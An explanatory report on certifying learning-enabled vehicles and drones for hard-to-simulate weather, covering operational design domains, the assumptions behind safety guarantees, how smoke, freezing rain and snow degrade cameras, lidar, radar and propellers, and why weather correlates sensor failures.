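# Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Weather That Is Hard to Simulate

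## What learning-enabled cyber-physical systems are and what certifying them requires

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones, modern aircraft, power grids and factory robots. In a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, at least one part of the software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. That part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Manufacturers use neural networks for tasks that hand-written code does badly, such as finding people in a camera image.

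Somebody has to show that such a machine is safe enough before it carries passengers or flies over a town. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of that evidence. This evidence is hard to collect for bad weather because wildfire smoke, freezing rain, heavy snow and flash floods are rare, vary from one occurrence to the next, and are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory or simulator.

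### From a camera image to the brakes and back

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides the work of a cyber-physical system into perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. For example, in a car that brakes for pedestrians, a camera records an image and sends it to the car's computer as a grid of numbers. A neural network processes the grid and outputs a box around whatever it classifies as a pedestrian, along with an estimated distance, for instance 30 metres. Planning software compares that distance with the distance the car needs to stop and requests braking if the margin is too small. The brakes slow the car, which changes the next image the camera records.

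This loop through the physical world distinguishes a cyber-physical system from a program that labels photographs. Khan and colleagues describe how an error at one stage carries over into the next until it reaches the actuators. Weather can enter the loop at both ends, between the pedestrian and the camera (as falling snow or ice on the glass) and between the tyre and the road.

In this car, only the network is a learning-enabled component. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from the US military research agency DARPA, defines the term more broadly, as any component whose behaviour depends on background knowledge acquired and updated through a learning process. This includes learned steering controllers as well as learned pedestrian detectors. The word "updated" matters because established assurance methods are based on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service.

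### What certification asks of conventional software

Engineers build conventional safety-critical software from written requirements. The ML Certification Workgroup's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) compares practice in cars, trains and aircraft. It defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a specification that people can validate and then use to check an implementation. An aircraft team starts from a function such as braking on the runway and rates the severity of its loss from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The team then breaks the function down into requirements for each system and piece of software, writes the code and tests it against them. Traceability means that an inspector can follow any test back to its requirement, and from there to the hazard that made the requirement necessary.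 Car makers follow a similar process under ISO 26262, a voluntary standard.

All of this depends on requirements that a system clearly meets or fails. An example would be "Apply full braking within 100 milliseconds of a collision warning," which a tester can check with a timing circuit.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, including weather, in which a system is designed to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. If the braking car's ODD includes snow, its safety case would have to cover snow; otherwise, it would have to explain what keeps the car out of snow.

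### Why nobody can write down "recognise a pedestrian in snow"

US regulators have written a testable requirement for a whole car. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to brake by itself for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and in the prescribed tests the car must not touch the mannequin. The tests are run at 0 to 40 °C on a dry surface with a friction coefficient of 1.02, with clean sensors, and never during precipitation or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. The standard covers weather only indirectly, by requiring the car to detect when an obstruction on its sensors has degraded performance and to tell the driver. In November 2026 the US road-safety agency proposed moving the compliance date for even this fair-weather requirement from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said, as Perez (2026)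 reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

Requirements are harder to write for the network than for the system that contains it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define a pedestrian in formal logic as an object with two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The logic is sound enough, but the network's input is a grid of pixels, so checking the definition requires defining "leg" in pixels, which nobody can do completely. Definitions in ordinary language have a similar problem. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users. It then tries "person", which the dictionary defines as "human", and never reaches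 a term that needs no further definition. Snow adds to the difficulty, because a person in a long coat may have no visible legs in heavy snowfall.

The workgroup concedes that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It is most serious where the concept is furthest from the raw data, which is also where neural networks are most useful. Control is easier to specify than perception. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that engineers can usually state the desired properties of a data-driven controller precisely, while for perception the training data serves as an implicit specification with no precise mathematical form.

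If the examples are the specification, the specification omits whatever they omit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system with a learned detector, addresses this openly. Its developers replaced the missing definition with requirements on the data and linked each one to the safety requirements it supports, which preserves traceability in a new form. They also left images of heavy snowfall out of the training data because such weather is outside the system's ODD. This choice is consistent, and it means the safety case contains no claim about how the detector behaves in heavy snowfall.

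Practitioners report the same difficulty in commercial work. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one supplier described clients who set clear accuracy targets and then send data that nobody could use to meet those targets. Another participant said that data specifications have to be developed with the supplier by trial and error. These are a few people's experiences, but they fit the theoretical argument.

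Measured performance is also hard to use directly in a safety argument, because developers count errors per image or per object, while safety engineers count failures per hour. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* shows how to convert between them. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, it will fail 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it has one obstacle to recognise each minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it has one each hour. The same network's hourly failure rate is therefore sixty times higher in the city, even before allowing for weather.

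### The research programmes

DARPA set up Assured Autonomy to close this gap through what it calls continual assurance, which starts with a provisional safety argument at design time and uses monitors to check and update that argument while the system runs. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first 18 months. In a trial with Boeing, a small test aircraft taxiing on an airfield detected that noise or an obstruction had spoiled its camera feed, and stopped until it could continue safely. An aircraft in the air cannot stop and wait. Other teams worked with an off-road military vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA listed robustness to environmental changes among the tasks for the second phase.

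The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed with a civilian programme, run with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years. NSF put $10.9 million into a first group of projects, including work on detecting unfamiliar data and on power systems under rare events. In the call, NSF warned that tests against a fixed set of examples give only limited assurance in unprecedented conditions, and it required every applicant to identify the environmental assumptions under which the promised safety would hold.

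### The assumption between model and world

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses that obligation as a formula. It starts from four things: a real system *w*, the environment *e* it runs in, a model *m* of the system, and the offline material *x* used to build the model, such as training data and calibration logs.

An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of *m* and *x*. Engineers can prove it at a desk. An operational guarantee, *G*, is a property of *w* in *e*, and it has to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. An assumption, *A*, is a statement about the whole combination *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*), which must be capable of being true and capable of being false. The three fit together like this:

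(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee in that environment.

The braking car makes a simple illustration. Let *d* be the true distance to a stationary pedestrian and *d̂* the network's estimate. Let *v* be the car's speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes take hold, *a* the deceleration the tyres can deliver and *ε* a bound on the perception error. The software brakes fully as soon as

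*d̂* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *ε*

The term *vτ* is the distance the car covers during the delay, and *v*²/(2*a*) is the distance it needs to brake to a stop. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than *ε*. By the time the true distance has shrunk to *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*), the estimate is at most *ε* above that, so the condition has been met and the car still has room to stop. This proves Ĝ, which states that the car in the model never hits the pedestrian. The assumption *A* has two clauses, that the real network's error stays within *ε* and that the real road allows a deceleration of at least *a*.

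The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 16.2 metres to stop. With an error bound of 2 metres, it starts braking when the network estimates that the pedestrian is 18.2 metres away. If freezing rain coats the camera window and the network overestimates the distance by 6 metres, the car starts to brake with 12.2 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If the camera stays clear but ice on the road cuts the available deceleration to 1 m/s², the car brakes on time but hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h.

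In both cases, *A* is false. The proof of Ĝ is still valid and the implication still holds, but without *A* they don't establish whether *G* is true. The car might still stop, perhaps because traffic had already slowed it, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect that. Engineers could repair the argument by raising *ε* to 6 metres and accepting earlier braking, but they would need to know that the error in freezing rain is 6 metres and not 15. If the network misses the pedestrian altogether, there is no estimate whose error they could bound.

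Engineers usually get the value of *ε* from measurements on recorded data, which means assuming no distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a component and the data it receives in use. Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that involves all four of *w*, *e*, *m* and *x*. A 2-metre bound measured on dry days carries over to freezing rain only if the images are alike in the relevant respects, and there is little reason to think they are.

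### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 to find out what the field takes for granted. Of these, 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with run-time assurance. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from the papers and labelled each by subject. An assumption could have more than one label, and the assumptions had 637 labels in total.

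Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels. These concerned how the authors had simplified the system and how far they trusted the simplification. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share under safety guarantees than under feasibility or performance guarantees. Assumptions specific to neural networks were even rarer, and mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Most papers with a network in the loop treated it like any other smooth function, so readers cannot tell whether anyone had examined the network's own properties.

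The survey also includes a good example, a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay on controllers that sometimes lose their measurements. It proves safety on the condition that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive readings go missing. An engineer can check whether that condition holds in a snowstorm by counting the blocked frames, but can't do a similar check for a braking proof that leaves its *ε* unstated.

These figures describe what researchers write, which may differ from what engineers at a manufacturer know. Li and colleagues searched for papers with explicit guarantees, so their sample leans towards modelling and verification and away from perception and deployment. Researchers may have left out some assumptions because of page limits, and some assumptions counted under the broad "abstraction" label may have belonged under sensing. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The general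 pattern is more believable, partly because there is an obvious reason for it. In *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the plan of the NSF-funded project behind the survey, Ruchkin observes that engineers struggle to understand and formalise assumptions about black-box components that take in very large amounts of data.

As a remedy the survey proposes that authors report their sensing conditions and show how the results change as those conditions worsen. For guarantees that involve chance, it recommends a standard form:

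Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − *α* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

The inner probability is over possible journeys, Ω, and means that the guarantee holds on at least a share 1 − *α* of them. The outer probability is over possible rounds of data collection, *D*. If a team repeated the collection many times, at least a share 1 − *δ* of its attempts would produce such a guarantee. Stating both probabilities makes a common weakness easier to see. A team that gathered all its data between May and September could report a tiny *α* and a tiny *δ*, but its guarantee would apply only to summer conditions.

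### Rare, poorly modelled and unlisted conditions

Difficult weather can undermine an assumption in different ways, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Some conditions are rare. A flash flood across a road is easy to describe, but a manufacturer may have only a handful of recordings of one. The weakness is in *x*, because a bound estimated from so few cases is unreliable. More recordings would help, but they are hard to get.

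Other conditions are familiar but poorly modelled. Drivers know about ice, but developers of automated vehicles may work with idealised friction values, and drone designers may assume standard-day conditions, as Khan and colleagues note. Here the fault is in *m*, so running the same simulation more times only repeats the error. Better measurements and better physics help. Freezing rain is poorly modelled nearly everywhere and is also rare in many places. The survey makes a related distinction between natural variability, which statistics can describe but nobody can remove, and ignorance, which research can reduce. Weather involves both, because it varies naturally and engineers have often modelled or tested it inadequately.

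Some conditions are missing from *A* because nobody thought of them, so no test targets them and no reviewer notices the omission. The car industry's guidance on the "safety of the intended function", which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, developers under this guidance should shrink the unknown and unsafe group "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", which does not define how much is enough. NSF concluded in its call for proposals that, since designers cannot list everything in advance, the system needs monitors that watch for unexpected hazards while it is running.

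## How smoke, freezing rain and snow affect sensors and vehicle control

Smoke mostly changes the air between a sensor and its target, while freezing rain coats sensor covers, roads, wings and propellers with ice. Snow fills the air, settles on sensors and reduces grip, often all within a few minutes.

A camera records visible light. A lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light, usually with a wavelength of 0.9 or 1.5 micrometres, and times the echoes to measure distances. Each scan produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of thousands of measured points. A radar does something similar with radio waves about 4 millimetres long. It also measures speed but locates objects less precisely than a lidar. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, so it needs no light source.

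### How particles in the air weaken a signal

Airborne particles absorb light or scatter it out of its path. Each metre of hazy air removes the same fraction of the light that remains, so the loss grows exponentially with distance. The extinction coefficient, *β*, measures how quickly this happens. Light from an object crosses the haze once on its way to a camera, but a lidar pulse has to cross it twice. For a target at distance *R*, this gives

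received power ∝ exp(−2*βR*)

The factor multiplies whatever signal the lidar would have received in clear air.

Visibility *V* gives an estimate of *β*. *V* is often defined as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, *β* = 3.912/*V*. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses both formulas in a toolkit that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data.

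Suppose the visibility is 100 metres and a pedestrian stands 50 metres away. Then *β* is 0.039 per metre, 2*βR* is 3.9, and the lidar receives about 2% of its clear-air signal. This matches the 2% in the definition of visibility because the pulse's round trip is 100 metres, the same as the visibility. If the pedestrian were 25 metres away, the lidar would receive 14% of its clear-air signal, and at 100 metres it would receive 0.04%.

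Whether 2% is enough depends on the lidar's power and sensitivity and on the target. The lidar might still detect a reflective road sign when it would miss a dark coat. Possenti and colleagues therefore use *V* to set the severity of a fault and caution that it does not model a lidar's detection range. The formula also omits the light that particles scatter straight back to the sensor, which can produce echoes where there is no object.

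### Smoke

In a camera image, smoke both dims the scene and adds a bright veil over it. The usual model, which the robot navigation system in *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) uses to recognise smoke, is

*I* = *J t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βR*)

Here *I* is the recorded brightness, *J* the object's brightness in clear air, *A* the brightness of the smoke and *t* the share of light that gets through. For the pedestrian 50 metres away, *t* is 14%, so the smoke has about six times the pedestrian's weight in the pixel's value, and edges and textures fade. Distant objects also take on an orange or brown tint, because a typical particle of wildfire smoke is a few tenths of a micrometre across and scatters blue light more strongly than red.

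Particle size also explains why longer infrared wavelengths penetrate smoke better. Scattering weakens rapidly once the wavelength is much larger than the particle. A particle 0.3 micrometres across is about half the wavelength of visible light, but only about a thirtieth of the wavelength a thermal camera records. Lidar wavelengths fall in between, so smoke scatters lidar light less than visible light, but lidar light has to pass through the smoke twice.

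*Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023) compared a colour camera, a 1.5-micrometre laser scanner, a thermal camera and a 77 GHz radar by burning a car tyre in front of them in an Austrian test tunnel. Ten target boards stood 15 to 66 metres away. In the first of two tests, the scanner lost the nearest board just under three minutes after it lost the farthest. It reached about 5 metres further than the colour camera in that test, but in the second it lost the boards slightly earlier than the camera did.

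The thermal camera detected the targets that the team had heated to about 40 °C, except for brief interruptions when flames or very hot smoke passed in front of it. The unheated boards were almost invisible to it at first because they were as cold as the tunnel. A thermal camera might therefore detect a pedestrian through smoke but miss a fallen tree. The radar kept detecting the five boards within its 40-metre range, and it registered firefighters who had practically disappeared from the colour image. Nobody could operate the radar during the densest smoke, so its performance in those conditions is unknown.

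Smoke from burning rubber in a tunnel differs from wood smoke on a road, and results for one infrared band do not necessarily hold for another. *Imaging sensor band comparison for situational awareness in wildfires* (Leslie, Follansbee et al., 2024) combines a radiation model with calibrated field measurements to find the band most likely to let drones that support fire crews see terrain, firefighters and flames continuously.

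More recent robot trials agree with the tunnel results on lidar and radar. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that drove outdoors among smoke generators. A method that estimated position from lidar and motion sensors failed as soon as the robot met smoke. The method that combined radar with lidar had an average position error of 0.55 metres, against 12.8 metres for the worst method tested. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), dense chemical smoke over a 20-by-20-metre area severely degraded the lidar data but did not affect the radar data. Both trials used artificial smoke, which Ladstaedter's team had found to be a poor substitute for a real fire.

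It can also be hard to tell from a lidar's own data that its performance has degraded. Smoke reduces the number of echoes and changes their density and brightness, but so do an open field, a dark wall or a sudden turn. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) concludes that no single measurement is a reliable sign of degradation, and combines several to decide when a robot should switch to radar.

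Smoke has little direct effect on tyres, but a drone near a fire has to fly through turbulence and hot, thin air. At a fixed rotor speed, thrust is roughly proportional to air density, so a rotor produces about 12% less thrust at 60 °C than at 20 °C.

### Freezing rain

Freezing rain consists of drops that have cooled below 0 °C without solidifying. They freeze on contact with a cold surface and leave glaze, a layer of clear, dense ice.

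Glaze on a camera window acts as an uneven extra lens. It smears and displaces outlines, which could produce a distance error like the 6 metres assumed in the earlier braking example. Ice on a lidar window blocks or deflects the laser beam over part of the field of view. Meltwater makes this worse for lidars that use 1.5-micrometre light, since water absorbs nearly all of it within a millimetre. Thermal cameras, which cope best with smoke, are more vulnerable still and may fail first in freezing rain, because even a thin film of ice is opaque to the radiation they record.

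In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, absorption and scattering by the falling drops reduce an automotive radar's echo from a target 50 metres away by only about a fifth. Material on the radar's cover is a bigger concern. Ice absorbs little when dry, but liquid water absorbs strongly, so half-melted ice can weaken the signal more than a hard frozen layer.

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road-safety agency, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) applied lasting contamination and damage to cameras, radars and lidars at three levels of severity. Road grime and poor repairs greatly reduced the sensors' range and the number of echoes. At the vehicle level, some driver-assistance features shut down, some performed worse and some showed no change. The study did not cover ice, which, unlike grime, can build up within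 minutes and fall off suddenly.

Glaze on the road reduces the total force a tyre can transmit, which lengthens stopping distances and lowers cornering speeds. On a bend of radius *r*, the highest speed a car can hold is √(*μgr*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravitational acceleration. For a radius of 50 metres, that is 71 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 25 km/h on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. Braking and steering share the available force, so braking hard in the bend leaves even less grip for steering. Clear ice looks much like wet asphalt to a camera, so the car may not detect it before the tyres slip.

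#### Ice on propellers and wings

Ice changes the shape of a wing, which lowers its lift and raises its drag. Propellers collect ice faster than wings because they move through the air faster. Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026), in *UAV Icing*, measured the effect of ice on a drone propeller 0.53 metres across. They ran it at 4,200 revolutions per minute in a refrigerated wind tunnel with an airspeed of 25 metres per second and sprayed it with supercooled droplets. They repeated each condition three times.

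Droplet size made the largest difference. After one minute, thrust had fallen by 25% with droplets of 20 micrometres, by 100% with 40 micrometres and by 120% with 60 micrometres. A loss of more than 100% means the propeller was holding the aircraft back. Of the three temperatures tested (−5, −10 and −15 °C), −5 °C did the most harm. Near freezing point, water spreads before it solidifies and forms irregular glaze. In colder air it freezes at once into rime, a type of ice that follows the shape of the blade more closely.

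In the runs with 40-micrometre droplets at −5 °C, the propeller threw off some of its ice after 25 to 35 seconds. Thrust recovered suddenly and then fell again. In two of the three runs, one blade shed its ice before the other, which can unbalance a propeller and make it vibrate. A flight controller therefore has to handle both the changes in thrust and the vibration.

Icing is especially dangerous for drones with several rotors, which stay level by varying thrust between them. If ice cuts one rotor's thrust by a quarter, the rotor has to turn about 15% faster to compensate, and its motor may not be able to. *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) warns that icing can quickly cause these drones to lose control. In tests the survey describes, coated propellers lost 75% less thrust than uncoated ones at −5 °C, but at −12 °C only one coating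 limited ice enough for the drone to keep hovering.

The tunnel results are a limited guide to freezing rain. The tests used droplets typical of icing clouds, but freezing rain drops are usually more than half a millimetre across, about ten times the largest size tested. The propeller also filled about 35% of the tunnel's cross-section, which disturbs the airflow. The worst temperature is not always −5 °C. In *Experimental Investigation of Icing Effects on a Hovering Drone Rotor Performance* (2022), large droplets did less harm at warmer temperatures because the rotor flung them off before they froze.

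Earlier simulations of the same propeller predicted that droplet size would have little influence, but the 2026 measurements showed the opposite. Flights in real icing weather are rarer than tunnel tests. *On the Performance Degradation of UAV Propellers* describes flights of an instrumented drone through thunderstorms and icing conditions and compares its propellers' performance with that in normal weather.

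### Snow

Snowflakes close to a lidar can reflect its pulses before they reach the road, filling the point cloud with false points. They also partly hide the objects behind them. In camera images, falling snow appears as spots or streaks, and snow on the ground covers lane markings and removes the contrast between road and verge. Thermal cameras lose the advantage they have in smoke because snowflakes are hundreds of times larger than the wavelengths these cameras record. Radar works well in falling snow but less well when there is wet snow on its cover.

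Snow reduces friction less than ice does. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of packed snow, a car can take the 50-metre bend at up to 44 km/h. But the coefficient can change within a few metres as the surface turns from cleared asphalt to slush or polished ice. If the left wheels are on asphalt and the right wheels are on snow, braking pulls the car to the left.

#### What researchers have recorded

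Snow is by far the best documented of the three conditions. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC, 2020) contains 75 drives through the Waterloo region of Ontario, totalling just over 20 kilometres. *LiSnowNet* (2022) puts CADC at 32,754 lidar scans and compares it with WADS, a winter dataset from Michigan that had only 1,828 scans but labelled every point, with separate classes for falling and settled snow. *ICM* (2026) describes the ACDC image dataset as 4,006 street scenes divided evenly among night, fog, rain and snow. RADIATE and K-Radar add radar recordings. *LIORNet* (2026) uses its own lidar data, collected in South Korea, Sweden and Denmark in snowfall ranging from ordinary to heavy enough for official warnings. None of these collections has a category for wildfire smoke or freezing rain.

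#### What detectors lose in real snow

A detector trained only in clear weather can perform very badly in snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports tests of lidar detectors on CADC's real snow scenes. A car detector trained on KITTI, a clear-weather dataset from Germany, scored 6.8 out of 100, while one trained on CADC's snow scenes scored 47.9. For pedestrians, the scores were 11.2 and 41.6.

Snow alone does not explain the whole gap, because KITTI's lidar has 64 laser channels and CADC's has 32. But the number of channels is unlikely to be the main cause, because detectors trained on the clear-weather part of nuScenes, a dataset recorded with a 32-channel lidar, did no better, scoring 5.9 for cars. Differences in streets, vehicles and sensor mounting remain possible causes alongside the weather.

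*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) examined the effect of snowfall itself by adding labels for 30,104 cars to WADS recordings and testing five detectors trained on KITTI. Falling snow made up 9% of the lidar points on average and as much as 28% in the worst scans. Filtering it out raised average precision, the detection score, by a mean of 6.7%, so falling snow did impair detection. Unexpectedly, all five detectors scored higher in scans with heavy snowfall than in scans with light snowfall, with or without the filter. CADC showed a similar but less consistent pattern, and filtering made almost no difference there.

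Snow on the cars themselves probably explains this. In scans with heavier snow, each car returned more lidar points, and the number of points was the best predictor of whether a detector would find it. Clean paint reflects much of a laser beam away like a mirror, while a coat of snow scatters it in all directions and makes the car slightly larger. The driving data alone cannot prove this explanation, but Yang and Bos support it with a separate controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles. They tested only cars. A pedestrian who has just stepped outside is a much smaller target and has no thick coat of snow.

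This result also makes older figures harder to interpret. Yang and Bos cite an earlier study in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, but that study merged four datasets recorded with different lidars. A manufacturer that only compares scores on snowy and clear days could overestimate or underestimate the danger, depending on which vehicles were on the road.

Differences between recorded scenes can also distort radar comparisons. In *RADE-Net* (2026), lidar and camera-lidar detectors outperformed radar in normal weather, but their scores dropped sharply in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The new radar-only detector beat them in almost every category of bad weather. The radar detectors also scored better in bad weather than in normal weather. Since snow does not improve a radar signal, the bad-weather recordings probably contained easier scenes. Radar still performed poorly on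 pedestrians and cyclists, who reflect radio waves weakly and appeared rarely in the data.

### Why sensors fail together and stay impaired

Engineers combine different sensors in the hope that one will work when another fails. If the sensors' errors were independent, the probability of a joint error would be the product of the individual probabilities, which is usually tiny. Weather makes this calculation unreliable because it affects all of a vehicle's sensors at once.

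*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) models a vehicle that follows the majority of three sensors. To use invented numbers, suppose it snows during 5% of driving time, and each sensor makes an error in 10% of its measurements in snow and 0.01% otherwise. Each sensor's overall error rate is then 0.51%. An engineer who knew only that figure and assumed the sensors' errors were independent would expect the majority to be wrong once in about 12,900 measurements. But the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time in snow, so it is wrong once in about 714 measurements overall, 18 times as often as the engineer expected.

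The example is optimistic because it assumes that the sensors err independently within the snowstorm, so shared weather is the only link between their errors. Berk and colleagues show that, for rare errors, the correlation between two sensors roughly equals the probability that the second makes an error when the first does. In the example, that probability is 9.8%, compared with an average error probability of 0.5%. The correlation may be stronger in reality, since spray from one lorry can cover a camera and a lidar together, and in the tunnel test those two sensors lost their targets at nearly the same time.

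Sensors based on different physics reduce the correlation. Radar and thermal cameras worked in smoke where the other two failed, and a radar keeps measuring distance when low sun blinds a camera. The gain is smaller if the neural networks that interpret the data share weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that networks made correlated errors even when they received different data, which were views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This is very different from combining a camera with a radar, as the paper acknowledges, but the result is a reason to measure independence before relying on it.

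Errors also persist over time. Driver-assistance software typically reacts only after several consecutive measurements agree, which filters out isolated mistakes. If a sensor had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a pedestrian in each measurement, ten misses in a row would be practically impossible. But a patch of ice on the sensor can hide the same pedestrian every time, causing 1,200 consecutive errors in one minute at 20 measurements a second.

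Berk and colleagues distinguish effects that last seconds, such as a gust of rain, from weather that raises the error rate for minutes or hours. In the first tunnel test, about 13 minutes passed from when the first target disappeared until all ten were visible again. Measurements from a single storm are therefore not independent trials. CADC's 75 drives took place on just three days, so its tens of thousands of scans provide much less independent evidence about winter weather than their number suggests.

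## Setting and enforcing limits on the weather a system may operate in

Many safety arguments depend at some point on keeping a vehicle out of weather, such as a snowstorm, in which it cannot perceive or steer reliably. The developer states weather limits in the ODD, and the operator keeps the vehicle inside them. This works only if the limits refer to quantities somebody can measure and the measurements are available before the weather arrives.

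### How engineers write an ODD

ISO 34503, an international standard for automated driving published in 2023, sorts operating conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including weather and light), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The developer lists attributes in each category, such as rainfall, and gives each one a value or range. A qualifier marks each entry as included in the operational design domain (ODD) or excluded from it.

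*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), adapts this table for aircraft. Its framework follows draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The system must work at each included value in every combination with the other included rows. If a row is excluded, nobody may operate the system in that condition, and a system already running must be switched off. Developers assume that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they must validate that assumption.

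An ODD covers every combination of the conditions it lists unless it includes a conditional limit. Suppose a car's ODD includes rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, visibility down to 200 metres, driving at night and road friction down to 0.4. The team may have tested each of these in otherwise good conditions, but the ODD allows all four at once. If the car can't handle them together, the developers need a conditional limit, such as a minimum visibility of 500 metres at night.

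The rule about missing attributes is riskier. If a team never thought about wildfire smoke, its table will have no row for it, and under the rule this amounts to a claim that smoke makes no difference.

### From the vehicle's weather to the network's data

Limits for a whole car or aircraft do not translate directly into limits for the neural network inside it. EASA uses "operational domain" for the complete system and "ODD" only for the learned component, whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the complete system.

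In the DLR framework, developers first identify the learned component's functions. They then decide whether each of the system's attributes matters to that component. Some attributes, such as altitude, set a physical range. Others, such as the behaviour of nearby traffic, mainly affect how often different kinds of data occur. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes fit neither group neatly and that developers have to use their judgement. The framework also has a fourth heading, operating parameters, for influences that come from the rest of the machine.

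The component's table has two extra columns, one for the expected distribution of the data and one for the sensor that supplies it. For the pedestrian-braking car, a few rows might look like this, with invented values:

| Attribute | Whole car | Learned detector | Expected distribution | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Include, 200 m or more | Include, 150 m or more | 5% of images below 500 m | Visibility meter, during data collection only |
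| Rainfall | Include, up to 10 mm/h | Include, up to 12 mm/h | 8% of images above 2 mm/h | Rain gauge, during data collection only |
| Ice on camera window | Exclude | Exclude | None | Camera self-check |
| Camera exposure time | Not listed | Include, 1 to 20 ms | Longer at night | Camera log |

The detector's ranges for visibility and rainfall are wider than the car's. Werner and colleagues allow for this because a component trained somewhat beyond the system's limits may perform better within them. Exposure time appears only at the component level because it is a property of the camera, but it determines how much raindrops blur in the image.

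A range alone is a weak requirement on data, because a dataset with a single foggy image could satisfy "visibility of 150 metres or more". The distribution column rules this out and gives engineers a reference for spotting distribution shift once the system is in service.

As the last column shows, a car on the road may have no instrument for measuring visibility or rainfall, although both affect every image. Developers can measure them while collecting data, but in service, enforcing the limit in a car without these instruments depends on information from outside the car or on an estimate from the images themselves.

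Werner and colleagues tried the framework on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of precalculated advice. The framework produced a more detailed component ODD than earlier attempts had. Those networks don't process camera images, however, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the method would capture snow or smoke. Subject-matter experts still have to review the finished ODD table for missing conditions.

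### Why "light snow" is not a testable limit

Weather observers in the United States grade falling snow by visibility. Snow is light if visibility exceeds half a mile, about 800 metres, and heavy if it is a quarter of a mile or less. A limit of light snow would allow a system to operate in very different conditions for a sensor. By the extinction formula, a lidar measuring a target 150 metres away in light snow receives about 23% of its clear-air signal when visibility is 800 metres and 79% when it is 5 kilometres.

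Visibility also fails to capture many of the ways snow affects a system. Dry, branching crystals block more light per gram than wet flakes, but wet flakes stick to sensor covers. Half an hour of light snow can hide lane markings, which may still be hidden an hour after the snow stops. The label may not even rank the danger correctly, since Yang and Bos found that car detectors scored higher in heavy snowfall than in light.

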